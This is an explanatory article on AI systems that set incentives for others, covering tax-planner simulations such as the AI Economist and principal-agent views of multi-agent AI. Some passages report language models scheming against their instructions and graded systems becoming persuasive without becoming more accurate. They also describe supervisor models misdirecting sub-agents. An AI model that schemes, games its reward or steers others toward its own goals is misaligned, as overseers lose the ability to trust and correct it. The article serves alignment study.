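# Who aligns an AI that sets incentives for others?

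## What is an AI mechanism designer, and why does its own reward matter?

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what agents do, or what they report about themselves, into outcomes and payments. Auctions, income taxes, bonus schemes and formulas for sharing out work are all mechanisms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) traces the formal idea to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every set of messages. Earlier theorists mostly studied when markets work well, whereas mechanism design, the field Hurwicz started, looks for the rules that give the best attainable result.

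An AI mechanism designer is an AI system that chooses or adjusts rules that set incentives for others. It might set tax rates in a simulated economy, bonuses for drivers on a ride-hailing platform, or the tasks and rewards of other AI agents in a team. The agents are whoever responds to the rules, human or artificial. The owner is the person, firm or public whose interests the designer should serve.

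Many such designers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever raised it. This number, the designer's training reward, can differ from the intended objective, which is what the owner wants. When the two differ, a designer that is very good at steering agents will steer them towards outcomes the owner does not want.

### Hidden information and hidden action

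Car insurance shows why good rules are hard to write. Before a driver signs a policy, she knows how she drives, but the insurer can only guess. Economists call this problem of hidden information adverse selection. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, careful drivers get a poor deal and tend to leave, so the remaining customers are riskier. After the driver signs, the insurer can't see how fast she drives or whether she locks the car. This problem of hidden action is called moral hazard. Full cover makes it worse, because a driver who bears none of the loss has less reason to take care.

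Insurers respond with a deductible, the part of each loss that the driver pays herself, which gives her back some reason to drive carefully. Offering a choice of policies also helps with hidden information, because drivers who expect few accidents tend to pick the cheap policy with the large deductible, which separates them from riskier drivers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) attributes the whole problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect measurement. Full insurance would do no harm if all drivers were equally careful whatever their cover, and an insurer that could see every careless act could refuse to pay for only the losses those acts caused.

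Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when honest reporting is each agent's best choice, and individually rational when nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out. Even a well-intentioned designer may have to give up some of the possible gains to meet both conditions. In an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Erika may sell a piano to Peter, and each knows only their own value for it. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then under the voluntary arrangement with the largest expected gains, the two trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. They miss seven-sixteenths of the trades that would have benefited both.

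Now suppose that software sets the premiums. The insurance company is the owner, the pricing system is the designer and the drivers are the agents. Economists call the party that delegates the "principal", but the term is ambiguous here because the pricing system is a principal to the drivers and an agent of the company. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish delegation from humans to AI, from AI to other AI, and from AI to humans, as when ride-hailing software allocates trips and sets performance metrics. They also expect agents to increasingly act for other users, firms or agents whose objectives are unknown to the parties the agents deal with.

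### Leaders and followers

A designer and its agents move in order. The designer commits to rules, the agents see the rules and respond, and the designer's reward depends on the response. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a current version in which the rules are side payments. Each follower already earns some reward for taking action a in situation s, and the leader adds a payment x(s, a) that can differ from follower to follower. Each follower then picks the behaviour that maximises its own total. The leader, for its part, chooses the payments x to maximise

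V(behaviour of the followers, given x) − w · C(x),

where V is the value of that behaviour to the leader, C(x) is the cost of the payments and w is the weight on cost. If a follower has several equally good replies, Wei and colleagues assume that it picks the one the leader likes best. A more cautious leader would plan for the worst of them.

The stated aim is to guide a system towards a human's intention. But the mathematics takes the reward function V as given, and the same procedure would run with a different one. Before the optimisation starts, somebody has to decide whether V captures the human's intention.

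When the designer and the agents both learn, training has two levels. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a leader-follower game as a nested training loop. The inner loop trains the follower until it has adapted to the current rules, and the outer loop then adjusts the rules. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used this nesting to train a simulated government to set taxes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such training is unstable because each side's environment keeps changing while the other side learns.

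### One worker and one tax rate

A small enough case can be solved by hand, without training. Suppose a worker earns 10 for each unit of labour l, and the designer taxes her wage at rate t. The effort of supplying l units lowers her payoff by l²/2, so each further unit tires her more than the last. In the inner loop, she chooses l to maximise her payoff, 10(1 − t)l − l²/2. This is largest when 10(1 − t) − l = 0, so she supplies l = 10(1 − t).

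The designer needs a reward for the outer loop. If the reward is total surplus, it equals the value of what the worker produces minus the disutility of her effort. Given her response to the tax, surplus is 10l − l²/2 = 50(1 − t²), so the best rate is zero. If the reward is tax revenue, it equals t · 10 · l = 100t(1 − t), so the best rate is one half. A reward that counts revenue in full and the worker's utility at half weight gives a best rate between zero and one half.

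| Training reward | Tax rate | Labour | Revenue | Worker's utility | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total surplus | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Revenue plus half the worker's utility | 1/3 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Revenue alone | 1/2 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

Only the designer's reward differs between the rows; the algorithm, the worker and the information stay the same. From the top row to the bottom row, the worker loses 37.5 and the treasury gains 25. The remaining 12.5 is lost to everyone because she no longer does some work that was worth doing. Unlike the missed piano sales, this loss does not come from hidden information, since the designer knows her wage and her cost of effort exactly.

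The revenue figure also depends on the designer anticipating how her labour responds to the rate. Raising t gains 100(1 − t) on the labour she already supplies and loses 100t because she supplies less, and the two cancel at one half. A designer that treated her labour as fixed would leave out the second term and raise t to 1, at which point she stops working and revenue is zero. Garrido-Merchán identifies this term as what separates a leader from a player who moves at the same time as everyone else. Skill at predicting agents therefore makes a designer better at increasing its reward, whatever that reward is.

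This doesn't prove that a zero tax is right, because total surplus gives equal weight to tax revenue and the money the worker keeps. A public that badly needs a hospital may well prefer 25 in revenue to 50 in private utility.

Economists have long known that designers have interests. Two decades ago Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Automated Mechanism Design for a Self-Interested Designer*, studied how a computer could find the best rules for a designer that cares only about the outcome it prefers and the payments it collects. Such a designer still has to look after the agents to some degree, because they can refuse to take part. The worker in the tax example can stop working and get zero. The revenue-maximising designer leaves her 12.5, but only because a higher rate would bring in less. Auctions show the same gap between revenue and welfare. When bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and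 1, a revenue-maximising seller refuses every bid below 1/2, even if the item is worthless to the seller and the bidder would have enjoyed it.

### Three ways a designer can be misaligned

If someone thinks the tax rate of one half is too high, there are at least three possible explanations for the rate, and they call for different remedies.

The reward may be badly written. Suppose the owner, here the public, wanted total surplus, but the engineers used revenue because the treasury can count it. Surplus is hard to measure because usually only the worker knows her cost of effort, so the engineers are strongly tempted to use a substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of imperfect proxy goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people grading them, but were right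 no more often than before. The solution is a better reward, if someone can write one. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that the trouble can start earlier, when the person who delegates has not yet worked out what she wants.

Training can also give a designer a goal other than its reward. In the standard example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) stresses that this can happen even when the reward is technically sound.

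The same problem can arise in the tax example. Suppose the reward correctly specifies total surplus, but the designer trains only on tax rates between 0 and 1. In that range, a rate of zero maximises both surplus and hours worked. Pursuing either goal therefore earns the same reward in training, and the designer might acquire either. If the designer can then pay subsidies, which are negative taxes, one that learned to maximise surplus will keep the rate at zero, but one that learned to maximise hours will subsidise work as heavily as it can. If it doubles the worker's wage, she works 20 units and produces 200 at an effort cost of 200, so total surplus falls from 50 to zero. The reward was already correct, so changing it would not have prevented this. Training under a wider range of conditions might have prevented it, as might some way of inspecting what the system had learned.

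In the remaining case, the technology works as intended. The owner wants revenue and rewards the designer for it, and the designer maximises revenue in a way that harms the worker. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when it also takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They imagine a developer, Mark, whose recommendation system succeeds in raising engagement on a social network. He learns that it also worsens political polarisation, but he does not change course. Better engineering would only make the system serve Mark's goals more effectively. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly argues that a system can perform well and be transparent, yet still pursue one group's goals to the detriment of others. Both papers conclude that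 such conflicts need governance as well as engineering.

A designer can choose t = 1/2 because its reward was badly written, or because its reward faithfully reflects the wishes of a greedy owner. An auditor cannot tell which from the rate alone. The auditor also has to know what the owner intended, and an owner who meant to take the revenue has a strong incentive to call it a mistake.

### When the supervisor has goals of its own

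Much current work on teams of AI agents leaves out conflicts of interest. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for example, studies agents that all work towards a shared goal, with no adversarial roles. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that it is no longer safe to assume agents share a goal. In the systems they describe, a supervisor splits a task into parts, hands the parts to sub-agents and combines the answers. The supervisor can monitor them only imperfectly, because each sub-agent works from its own context window, the limited stretch of text that a language model can take in at once. A model's intentions also can't simply be read off its parameters, and a sub-agent may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. A supervisor that tried to follow everything its sub-agents did would lose the benefit of delegating.

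As evidence of the conflict of interests, they cite experiments in which language models schemed, that is, covertly pursued goals at odds with their instructions. They classify scheming as moral hazard when a model secretly works against its current instructions, and as adverse selection when it conceals its nature until it has won trust and autonomy. These categories are useful because economics has remedies for both problems, such as monitoring, screening and pay that depends on results.

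The worked example involves an employer and a miner at a gold mine. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. The employer cannot see how hard the miner works. With a fixed wage, the miner shirks, the employer pays as little as possible, and expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises expected profit to about $1,433.

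One objection is that language models may not be the rational maximisers of economic theory. Rauba and colleagues answer that developers train models to optimise objectives, so the theory may suit them better than it suits people. They support this with argument rather than measurement, and they acknowledge that applying the theory to models that supervise other models is forward-looking. Korinek and Balwit describe a more basic difference between AI systems and people. An employer has to take a worker's goals as given and influence behaviour through rewards and penalties, whereas the maker of an AI system can try to build the right goals in. Incentives matter most when that attempt fails, or when the party using the model cannot retrain it.

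Rauba and colleagues attribute conflicting goals mainly to the sub-agents. They define agency loss as the gap between the outcome the principal intends and the outcome that occurs, and they allow that the principal, and even the mechanism designer, may be an AI system. They therefore judge everyone else against the supervisor's intention, which fails as a standard if the supervisor has goals of its own. In the tax example, the worker responds exactly as the revenue-maximising designer predicts, so the agency loss between them is zero, even though a public that wanted to maximise total surplus has lost 12.5.

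The gold mine example changes in the same way if an AI supervisor sets the miner's bonus out of the owner's money and its training reward is the number of good finds. Any bonus of $100 or more makes the miner work hard and produces the same number of finds, so the supervisor has no incentive to stop at $100. The owner's expected profit is $1,500 minus two thirds of the bonus. If the bonus is above $750, the owner would do better to pay no bonus and let the miner shirk. Monitoring the miner more closely would not reveal the problem, since the miner works hard throughout.

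Monitoring, screening and bonuses make sub-agents more responsive to the supervisor, whatever its goals are. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of language models in which one hands tasks to the other. Their results suggest that the delegating model is the critical control point. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train teams of language models, lists "orchestrator misdirection" among the threats specific to such teams. An owner can apply the economists' theory one level up, treating the supervisor as an agent whose own reward needs careful design, though whoever checks the supervisor may then need checking too.

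## How does the AI Economist learn to set taxes?

The AI Economist is a simulated government that learns to set income tax rates by trial and error while simulated taxpayers learn how to respond. Zheng and colleagues, who call this government the planner, released a first version in April 2020 and a fuller one in August 2021. They published the planner's training reward as a formula, so outsiders can check exactly what it was trained to maximize.

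### The simulated economy

The economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four agents, or 40 by 40 with ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain squares, and agents collect them and sell them to one another for at most 10 coins a unit. An agent can build a house from one unit of each and earns between 10 and 30 coins for it, depending on a building skill that stays fixed throughout the run. Unskilled agents learned to live by gathering and selling, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed these occupations into them.

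Each run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, and every agent faces the same rates. Rates must be multiples of 5%, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules. A marginal rate applies only to the income inside its bracket. If the planner charges 10% on the first 9 coins and 20% on the next 30, an agent earning 29 coins pays 0.9 + 4 = 4.9 coins. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the agents, so a low earner can get back more than it paid.

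The planner receives data on each agent's coins and materials, the market prices and last year's incomes, but not on the agents' skills. This is a version of the car insurer's problem, because an agent with a low income may be unskilled or may have worked little.

### What the agents and the planner maximise

An agent that holds C coins and has done L units of labour has utility

u = (C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L.

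The exponent makes each further coin worth less than the one before. Another coin is worth about 0.35 units of labour to an agent with 100 coins, and about 0.20 to an agent with 1,000. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour and earns the least skilled builder 10 coins. If this builder pays no tax and finds its materials for free, it gains from building when it has 100 coins but stops somewhere below 1,000. With four agents and a marginal tax rate of 60%, it would already stop at 100 coins, although it gets a quarter of its tax back.

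In training, an agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility since the previous step. Apart from a discount for delay, these changes add up to the utility gained over the whole run, so the agent gets feedback at each step while still learning to increase the total. The planner's reward is likewise the change in social welfare since the previous step. The reward is simpler in *Large Legislative Models* (2024), a later study of AI policymaking, where the planner acts only once per run and so receives the welfare of the entire run as a single reward.

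Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two welfare functions. The first, a utilitarian function, averages the agents' utilities with weights inversely proportional to their wealth, so an agent with 100 coins counts ten times as much as one with 1,000. The second multiplies productivity, the total number of coins, by an equality index that is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. The second function ignores effort, so a planner trained on it gains whenever agents work longer and earn more coins at the same level of equality, however tired they get. The owner has to decide whether that is acceptable.

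### Why the training needs stages

This kind of training is fragile early on, when the agents are inexperienced. Most actions require labour and few earn anything, so an agent that explores at random loses utility and may settle on doing nothing. A planner that explores at random makes this worse, because it occasionally tries a tax rate close to 100% and wipes out the income of an agent that had just started to improve. The planner can also wrongly learn that high rates are harmless if agents have not yet adjusted their work to the tax. The designer in the one-worker example made the same mistake by treating labour as fixed.

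Zheng and colleagues deal with this by introducing the penalty for working and the taxes in stages. The agents first train without taxes, while the penalty for working starts low and rises to its full level. (This phase lasts 50 million steps according to the text of the 2021 paper and 25 million according to its list of settings.) Training then continues with taxes for another billion steps, with a ceiling on rates that starts at 10% and gradually rises. Early in this second phase, the training procedure also rewards the planner for being unpredictable, so the agents practise under a wide range of tax rates. As this bonus shrinks, the planner settles on the schedules that score well.

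The planner's score for a tax schedule is unreliable until the agents have learned to respond well to it, so the agents have to learn faster than the planner. In each round of training, the agents' network receives ten times as many updates as the planner's, at three times the learning rate.

All the agents share one neural network. They behave differently because each sees its own skill, location and possessions, but the planner is in effect adapting to a single learner. Only tests on independently trained agents could show how much the results depend on this. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Pranjal Rawat raises the related concern that Zheng and colleagues never name the equilibrium that the planner and the agents are supposed to reach together. If several stable outcomes exist, the staged training may determine which one is reached, and no experiment tested whether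 a different start would have led to a different tax.

### The comparison with Saez

The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at income z as

τ(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a · e).

Here G is the value society puts on an extra coin for people who earn more than z, relative to a coin of tax revenue. The number a depends on how incomes are spread at and above z. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%.

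In the one-worker example from the previous section, the worker's income is proportional to the share she keeps, so e = 1, and the tax is flat, so a = 1. Setting G to 1, 1/2 and 0 in the formula gives rates of 0, 1/3 and 1/2, the same as in that section's table.

To check their method against a known answer, Zheng and colleagues first built an economy that meets the formula's assumptions. In it, 100 agents each choose their working hours once, and nobody's choice affects anyone else. The AI Economist learned nearly the same tax schedule as the formula gives, and the small difference in welfare was not statistically significant.

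In Gather-Trade-Build, with four agents on an open map, the planner beat the Saez tax by over 8% on the utilitarian measure and by over 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were over 2% and 8.6%. (The 2020 version had reported 16% on equality times productivity.) The planner also did better than no taxes and a schedule modelled on the 2018 US federal income tax. Across all the maps and both measures, every comparison was statistically significant except one with the US schedule on a divided map.

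Saez's formula assumes that each person responds only to the tax. In Gather-Trade-Build, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins leads the most skilled agent to build less and buy fewer materials. Prices and sales then fall, and the two least skilled agents lose income, although neither earns nearly enough to pay the higher rate. A standard regression on the agents' incomes gives an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula performs best with an elasticity of about 3, which makes up for some of the losses it leaves out. With G = 0.4 and a = 1.5, using the higher elasticity lowers the recommended rate from 31% to 12%. Zheng and colleagues searched for the best-performing elasticity in each setting and used it for the Saez tax, so a poorly chosen elasticity does not explain why the AI Economist outperformed it.

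One builder's purchases can move the price in a market of four agents, but affect it less in a larger one. The smaller gains with ten agents fit that explanation, although two population sizes are too few to establish a trend. Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking depends on the choice of welfare function and on the agents being limited to the actions the simulator allows. There are fifty such actions: four moves, 44 kinds of trade offer, building, and doing nothing. Agents can't respond to a tax by emigrating, hiding income, hiring an accountant or voting.

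### How the agents gamed the tax

Even with so few options, the high-earning agents learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income, and so paid less than if they had earned the same total evenly.

A made-up schedule shows why shifting income between years can lower an agent's taxes. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on anything above, an agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. An agent that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 40 + 10 = 50. If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 20 and the uneven earner pays 50, so shifting income no longer helps. Zheng and colleagues saw income shifting under the Saez tax and the AI Economist, which both tax some high incomes more lightly than lower ones, but not under the US-style schedule, where rates only rise.

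The planner created the loophole that its agents used. Its reward penalizes avoidance only as far as avoidance lowers welfare, and the learned taxes beat the alternatives even with avoidance included. Perhaps the planner found that closing the loophole would reduce welfare overall. It may just as well have failed to find a better schedule without the loophole, and we can't tell which from the welfare score alone. A finance ministry might object in either case, since only agents with high incomes to shift around can benefit, but the reward doesn't account for that objection. Rawat describes a larger successor, TaxAI, with up to ten thousand households, some of which also learned avoidance strategies.

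### Schedules that nobody could explain

With four agents on the open map, the planner charged its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest rates in the brackets on either side. Under this schedule, the most skilled agent transferred 46% more wealth to the others than under the alternatives, and the least skilled earned 9% more from trade. The planner learned different schedules on other maps. On a map split in two by water, one half has both wood and stone and the other has only stone. There, a planner trained to maximize equality times productivity taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins more lightly than incomes below 84 when the two most skilled agents lived in the richer half, and more heavily when they lived in the poorer half.

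Zheng and colleagues could trace individual effects, such as the fall in the builder's purchases, but wrote that it was "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the schedules as a whole. They took the differences in schedules between maps as evidence that the method adapts, because each schedule maximised welfare in its own setting. This reasoning relies heavily on the simulator. A schedule that exploited some quirk of the program, such as the cap of 10 coins on prices, would also score well, vary from map to map and look just as strange. An owner who understands the reward but not the schedule can't tell whether the tax scores well because it is well designed or because it happens to exploit such a quirk.

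Zheng and colleagues also warned that someone could manipulate a larger future version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind the results of an AI system. A schedule that nobody can explain makes such manipulation harder to detect, because critics can't point to the rate that reveals it. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues propose letting outsiders inspect the code and publishing documentation of the models and data. This should work quite well against a dishonest owner of the AI Economist, since anyone who tilted the welfare weights towards the rich would have to do it in a formula that others can read. It offers less protection against another danger they mention, training data that leaves out parts of the workforce, because the formula would still look fair.

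### Planners built on language models

More recent planners replace some or all of the specially trained networks with language models, which can make the objective harder to find. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) still uses a formula. The planner tries to maximise the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income. The workers are 100 personas, all played by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their earning power is drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. Each persona has a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who feels that high taxes punish success, and chooses how many hours to work.

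The simulator writes past tax rates and the resulting welfare scores into the planner's prompt, and the planner proposes changes of up to 20 percentage points per bracket. The internal parameters of the planner and the workers stay fixed. Timing was again a problem. The planner reached 90% of the best attainable welfare when the tax year lasted 128 steps, but only 62% when it lasted 8, because the workers had no time to adjust.

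The abstract reports an improvement on the Saez tax, but in the detailed results the planner ends up 10 to 35% short of the Saez optimum. That benchmark was not independent, because Karten and colleagues found the Saez rates by adjusting the planner's own solution. They also report a 93% gain in welfare over the actual US tax schedule. The workers in that comparison lose utility when they are dissatisfied with the tax, and a mismatch of a single bracket halves their utility. A planner can therefore raise measured welfare a great deal by making workers content with the tax, even if their incomes hardly change.

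In some runs, the workers elected the planner from among themselves, so the planner had a personal stake in the tax. With three workers, two repeatedly voted each other into office and kept the third about 25% worse off.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives the planner no formula. It simulates 50 households over 120 months, with a language model from the Qwen family playing each household and another instance playing the government. The researchers give the government model a list of incomes, wealth, past tax rates and recent figures for productivity and equality. They then ask it for "a society that you consider best for society" and grant it total freedom over the rates. They scored the outcome by multiplying equality by productivity. TaxAgent matched the Saez and US taxes for the first 40 months and scored higher after that.

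Wang and colleagues observe that the planner put equality first, though nobody had asked it to. That priority came from somewhere in the language model's training, so an auditor would not find it by reading the simulation code. Two other language models gave broadly similar results, though the score slipped after month 100 when GPT-4o was the planner. This is some evidence that the priority is widespread among current models, but it doesn't show that the public who would pay the taxes shares it.

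The newest of these systems puts more effort into modelling the citizens. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated households to imitate the recorded behaviour of real ones, and fitted the rest of the economy to national statistics. A language model then tested tax policies in the simulation before choosing one. For 2025, simulated GDP was 8.89% higher than when a language model chose without testing, and 10.29% higher in a scenario with an epidemic. Unlike either of the AI Economist's formulas, GDP does not reflect how money is distributed.

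| Planner | What it pursued | Who the citizens were | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist (Zheng and colleagues) | One of two welfare formulas | 4 or 10 agents sharing one trained network | 2 to 12% above Saez on open maps |
| LLM Economist (Karten and colleagues) | Utility weighted towards low incomes | 100 personas played by a language model | 10 to 35% below Saez |
| TaxAgent (Wang and colleagues) | Whatever it considered best for society | 50 households played by a language model | Above Saez after month 40 |
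| Economic world model (Mi and colleagues) | GDP | Households imitating real data | 9 to 10% above a planner without the simulation |

### Simulated citizens and real people

All of these results come from simulators, whose results can conflict on basic questions. Productivity was always highest without taxes in Gather-Trade-Build, because taxes discourage work, but it was lowest without taxes in TaxAgent's economy. The two measure productivity differently (total coins in one, average wealth in the other), but a government that wanted to know whether taxes shrink the economy would get opposite answers. Some results are also implausibly large. Rawat describes a planner for 1,000 households that improved output per head nineteenfold over the 2022 US income tax. No tax reform could do that in a real country, so the figure must reflect how the simulated economy works.

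Zheng and colleagues tested one of their taxes on people in the 2020 version of the paper. They recruited US participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that grew with their utility in the game. Groups of four played five-minute rounds under different taxes. The AI tax was a fixed schedule taken from the simulations and named "Camelback" for its shape, so no participant faced a planner that was learning. People earned less than the AI agents, so Zheng and colleagues divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

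Camelback did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. It significantly outperformed all three alternatives on a welfare measure weighted towards the poor. That is encouraging for a schedule that no human had tested before, but the experiment left out trade because participants found every trading screen too hard to use. Trade is where the AI Economist gained its advantage in the simulations, so the experiment couldn't show whether that advantage carries over to people. Zheng and colleagues also dropped the 14 of 125 rounds with productivity below 1,000 coins, mainly to exclude participants with connection problems. Since a tax can lower productivity, dropping these rounds may have removed part of the effect they were measuring.

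The human participants also behaved differently from the AI agents. Some trapped others in corners or blocked them from reaching the wood and stone. The AI agents had learned not to waste time on this, so a planner trained only on them would not have learned to handle it.

Language models have absorbed a great deal of human writing, but they may only partly solve this problem, because they can match the totals for a group while getting the individuals wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on jobs, makes a reasonable case that they are useful because simulated workers can be placed in a future for which no data exist. It points to one project that simulated the labour-force participation of 8.4 million New Yorkers and checked the totals against official statistics. In the experiments of *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), however,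 language models reproduced how much groups of people cooperate, but not the variety of individual behaviour or how it depends on what others do. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) cautions that a model can also match the effect of a change on people for the wrong reason.

According to *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), language models tend to capture only a narrow, typical part of human behaviour, and their simulations can change with the wording of the prompt. The missing variety is a serious gap for taxes, because an income tax raises much of its money from people who are not typical. The wording has an especially direct effect in LLM Economist, because a language model wrote the biographies and many of them state the persona's opinion of taxes, so when the entrepreneur objects to a high rate, the simulation may just be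 repeating its instructions.

Mi and colleagues avoid stereotypes of this kind by imitating real households. Their simulated distribution of household consumption overlaps with the real one by 94.9%, and their one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output and consumption. Changes in individual working hours, which a tax planner most needs to know, were harder to predict.

Imitation also faces the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 objection that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so past patterns may not hold under a new policy. Zheng and colleagues say their system escapes this critique because its agents relearn their behaviour under every tax. The agents do relearn, but they are not people. Households copied from data resemble people more closely, but their behaviour was learned under past taxes. Rawat adds that models of human responses built by imitation are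 not robust against people who realise that someone is modelling them and act accordingly.

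## How can a designer steer agents by predicting how they learn?

The AI Economist found its taxes by trying them out while the agents slowly adjusted. A designer that knows how the agents learn can instead calculate how a payment will change their behaviour. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) presents such a designer, called a planning agent. It watches others play a game and adds rewards or penalties to their payoffs to try to maximise the total payoff.

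They tested it on social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player has a reason not to. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known of these games, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so two learners that each pursue their own payoff end up with 1 each instead of 3.

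With unlimited funds, the planner could solve this by paying each player an amount equal to the other's payoff, which would give both a reason to maximise the total. It is harder to learn small payments that still work.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this job. The players have already acted when the planner makes a payment, so the payment doesn't affect that round's total payoff. It changes what the players learn, and the benefit appears only in later rounds. Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planner anticipate the players' next learning step.

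Suppose each player i has a parameter θᵢ, a number that controls how likely it is to cooperate. Vᵢ is the payoff it can expect from the game, Pᵢ is the extra payoff it can expect from the planner, and ηᵢ sets the size of its learning steps. The player moves its parameter in whichever direction raises its expected payoff, and moves further where the slope is steeper:

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ · ∂(Vᵢ + Pᵢ)/∂θᵢ.

The planner tries to increase W, the sum of all the Vᵢ, which leaves out its own payments. After the players have taken their steps, the total payoff is approximately

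W + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∂W/∂θᵢ.

This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats W as a straight line over the short distance the players move. Now let x be a parameter of the planner, such as the size of a bonus. In these formulas only Pᵢ depends on x, so the effect of a slightly larger x on the future total is

Σᵢ ηᵢ · (∂²Pᵢ/∂x∂θᵢ) · (∂W/∂θᵢ).

The planner changes x by this amount times its own step size. The first bracket measures how strongly a larger x would push player i towards cooperating, and the second measures how much that push would raise the total.

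### One update in numbers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If the players cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂, player 1's expected payoff is 1 − p₁ + 3p₂, and the expected total is W = 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂. Each player's probability depends on a parameter θ through p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). As in the experiments, both players start with a 25% chance of cooperating. At that point, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.1875 per unit of θ.

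A simplified planner can only give players a bonus x for cooperating, and it starts with x = 0. All step sizes here are 1 to keep the numbers readable, but the experiments used 0.01. With no bonus, cooperating lowers each player's payoff by 1, so each player lowers θ by 0.1875, and their chance of cooperating drops from 25% to about 22%.

Meanwhile, the planner calculates its own update. A larger bonus raises each player's θ at a rate of 0.1875, and a higher θ raises the total at a rate of 2 × 0.1875 = 0.375. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.07 per player, or 0.14 for both, so x rises from 0 to 0.14.

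A bonus of 0.14 is too small to make cooperation worthwhile, but it reduces the advantage of defecting from 1 to 0.86. If both sides repeat the calculation, the bonus passes 1 after fifteen updates. By then the players cooperate only about 12% of the time, but cooperation then starts to rise. The planner raises the bonus above 1 without working out that it has to.

Nothing in this simple version stops the bonus from growing further. Baumann and colleagues cap each reward or penalty at 3 and reduce the planner's score slightly, by an amount that grows with the expected rewards and penalties. They also use a small neural network as the planner, which can set a different reward or penalty for every outcome of the game.

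### Cooperation with and without the planner

The experiments also included two other games, Chicken and Stag Hunt. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator 2, so a player does best to do the opposite of the other. In Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator 0, so a player does best to copy the other. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis that extends the earlier paper, reports the chance that both players cooperate after 4,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs. For the switch-off test, the players trained for another 4,000 episodes without the planner.

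| Game | No planner | With planner | After switch-off | Planner may only redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 91.4% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 98.9% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 69.2% |

The planner got the players to cooperate in all three games, but the benefit varied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it nearly tripled the total payoff, from 2.02 to 5.98. In Chicken, it raised the total only from 5.44 to 6.00, because even without the planner, one player usually cooperated while the other defected. The method also worked in a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

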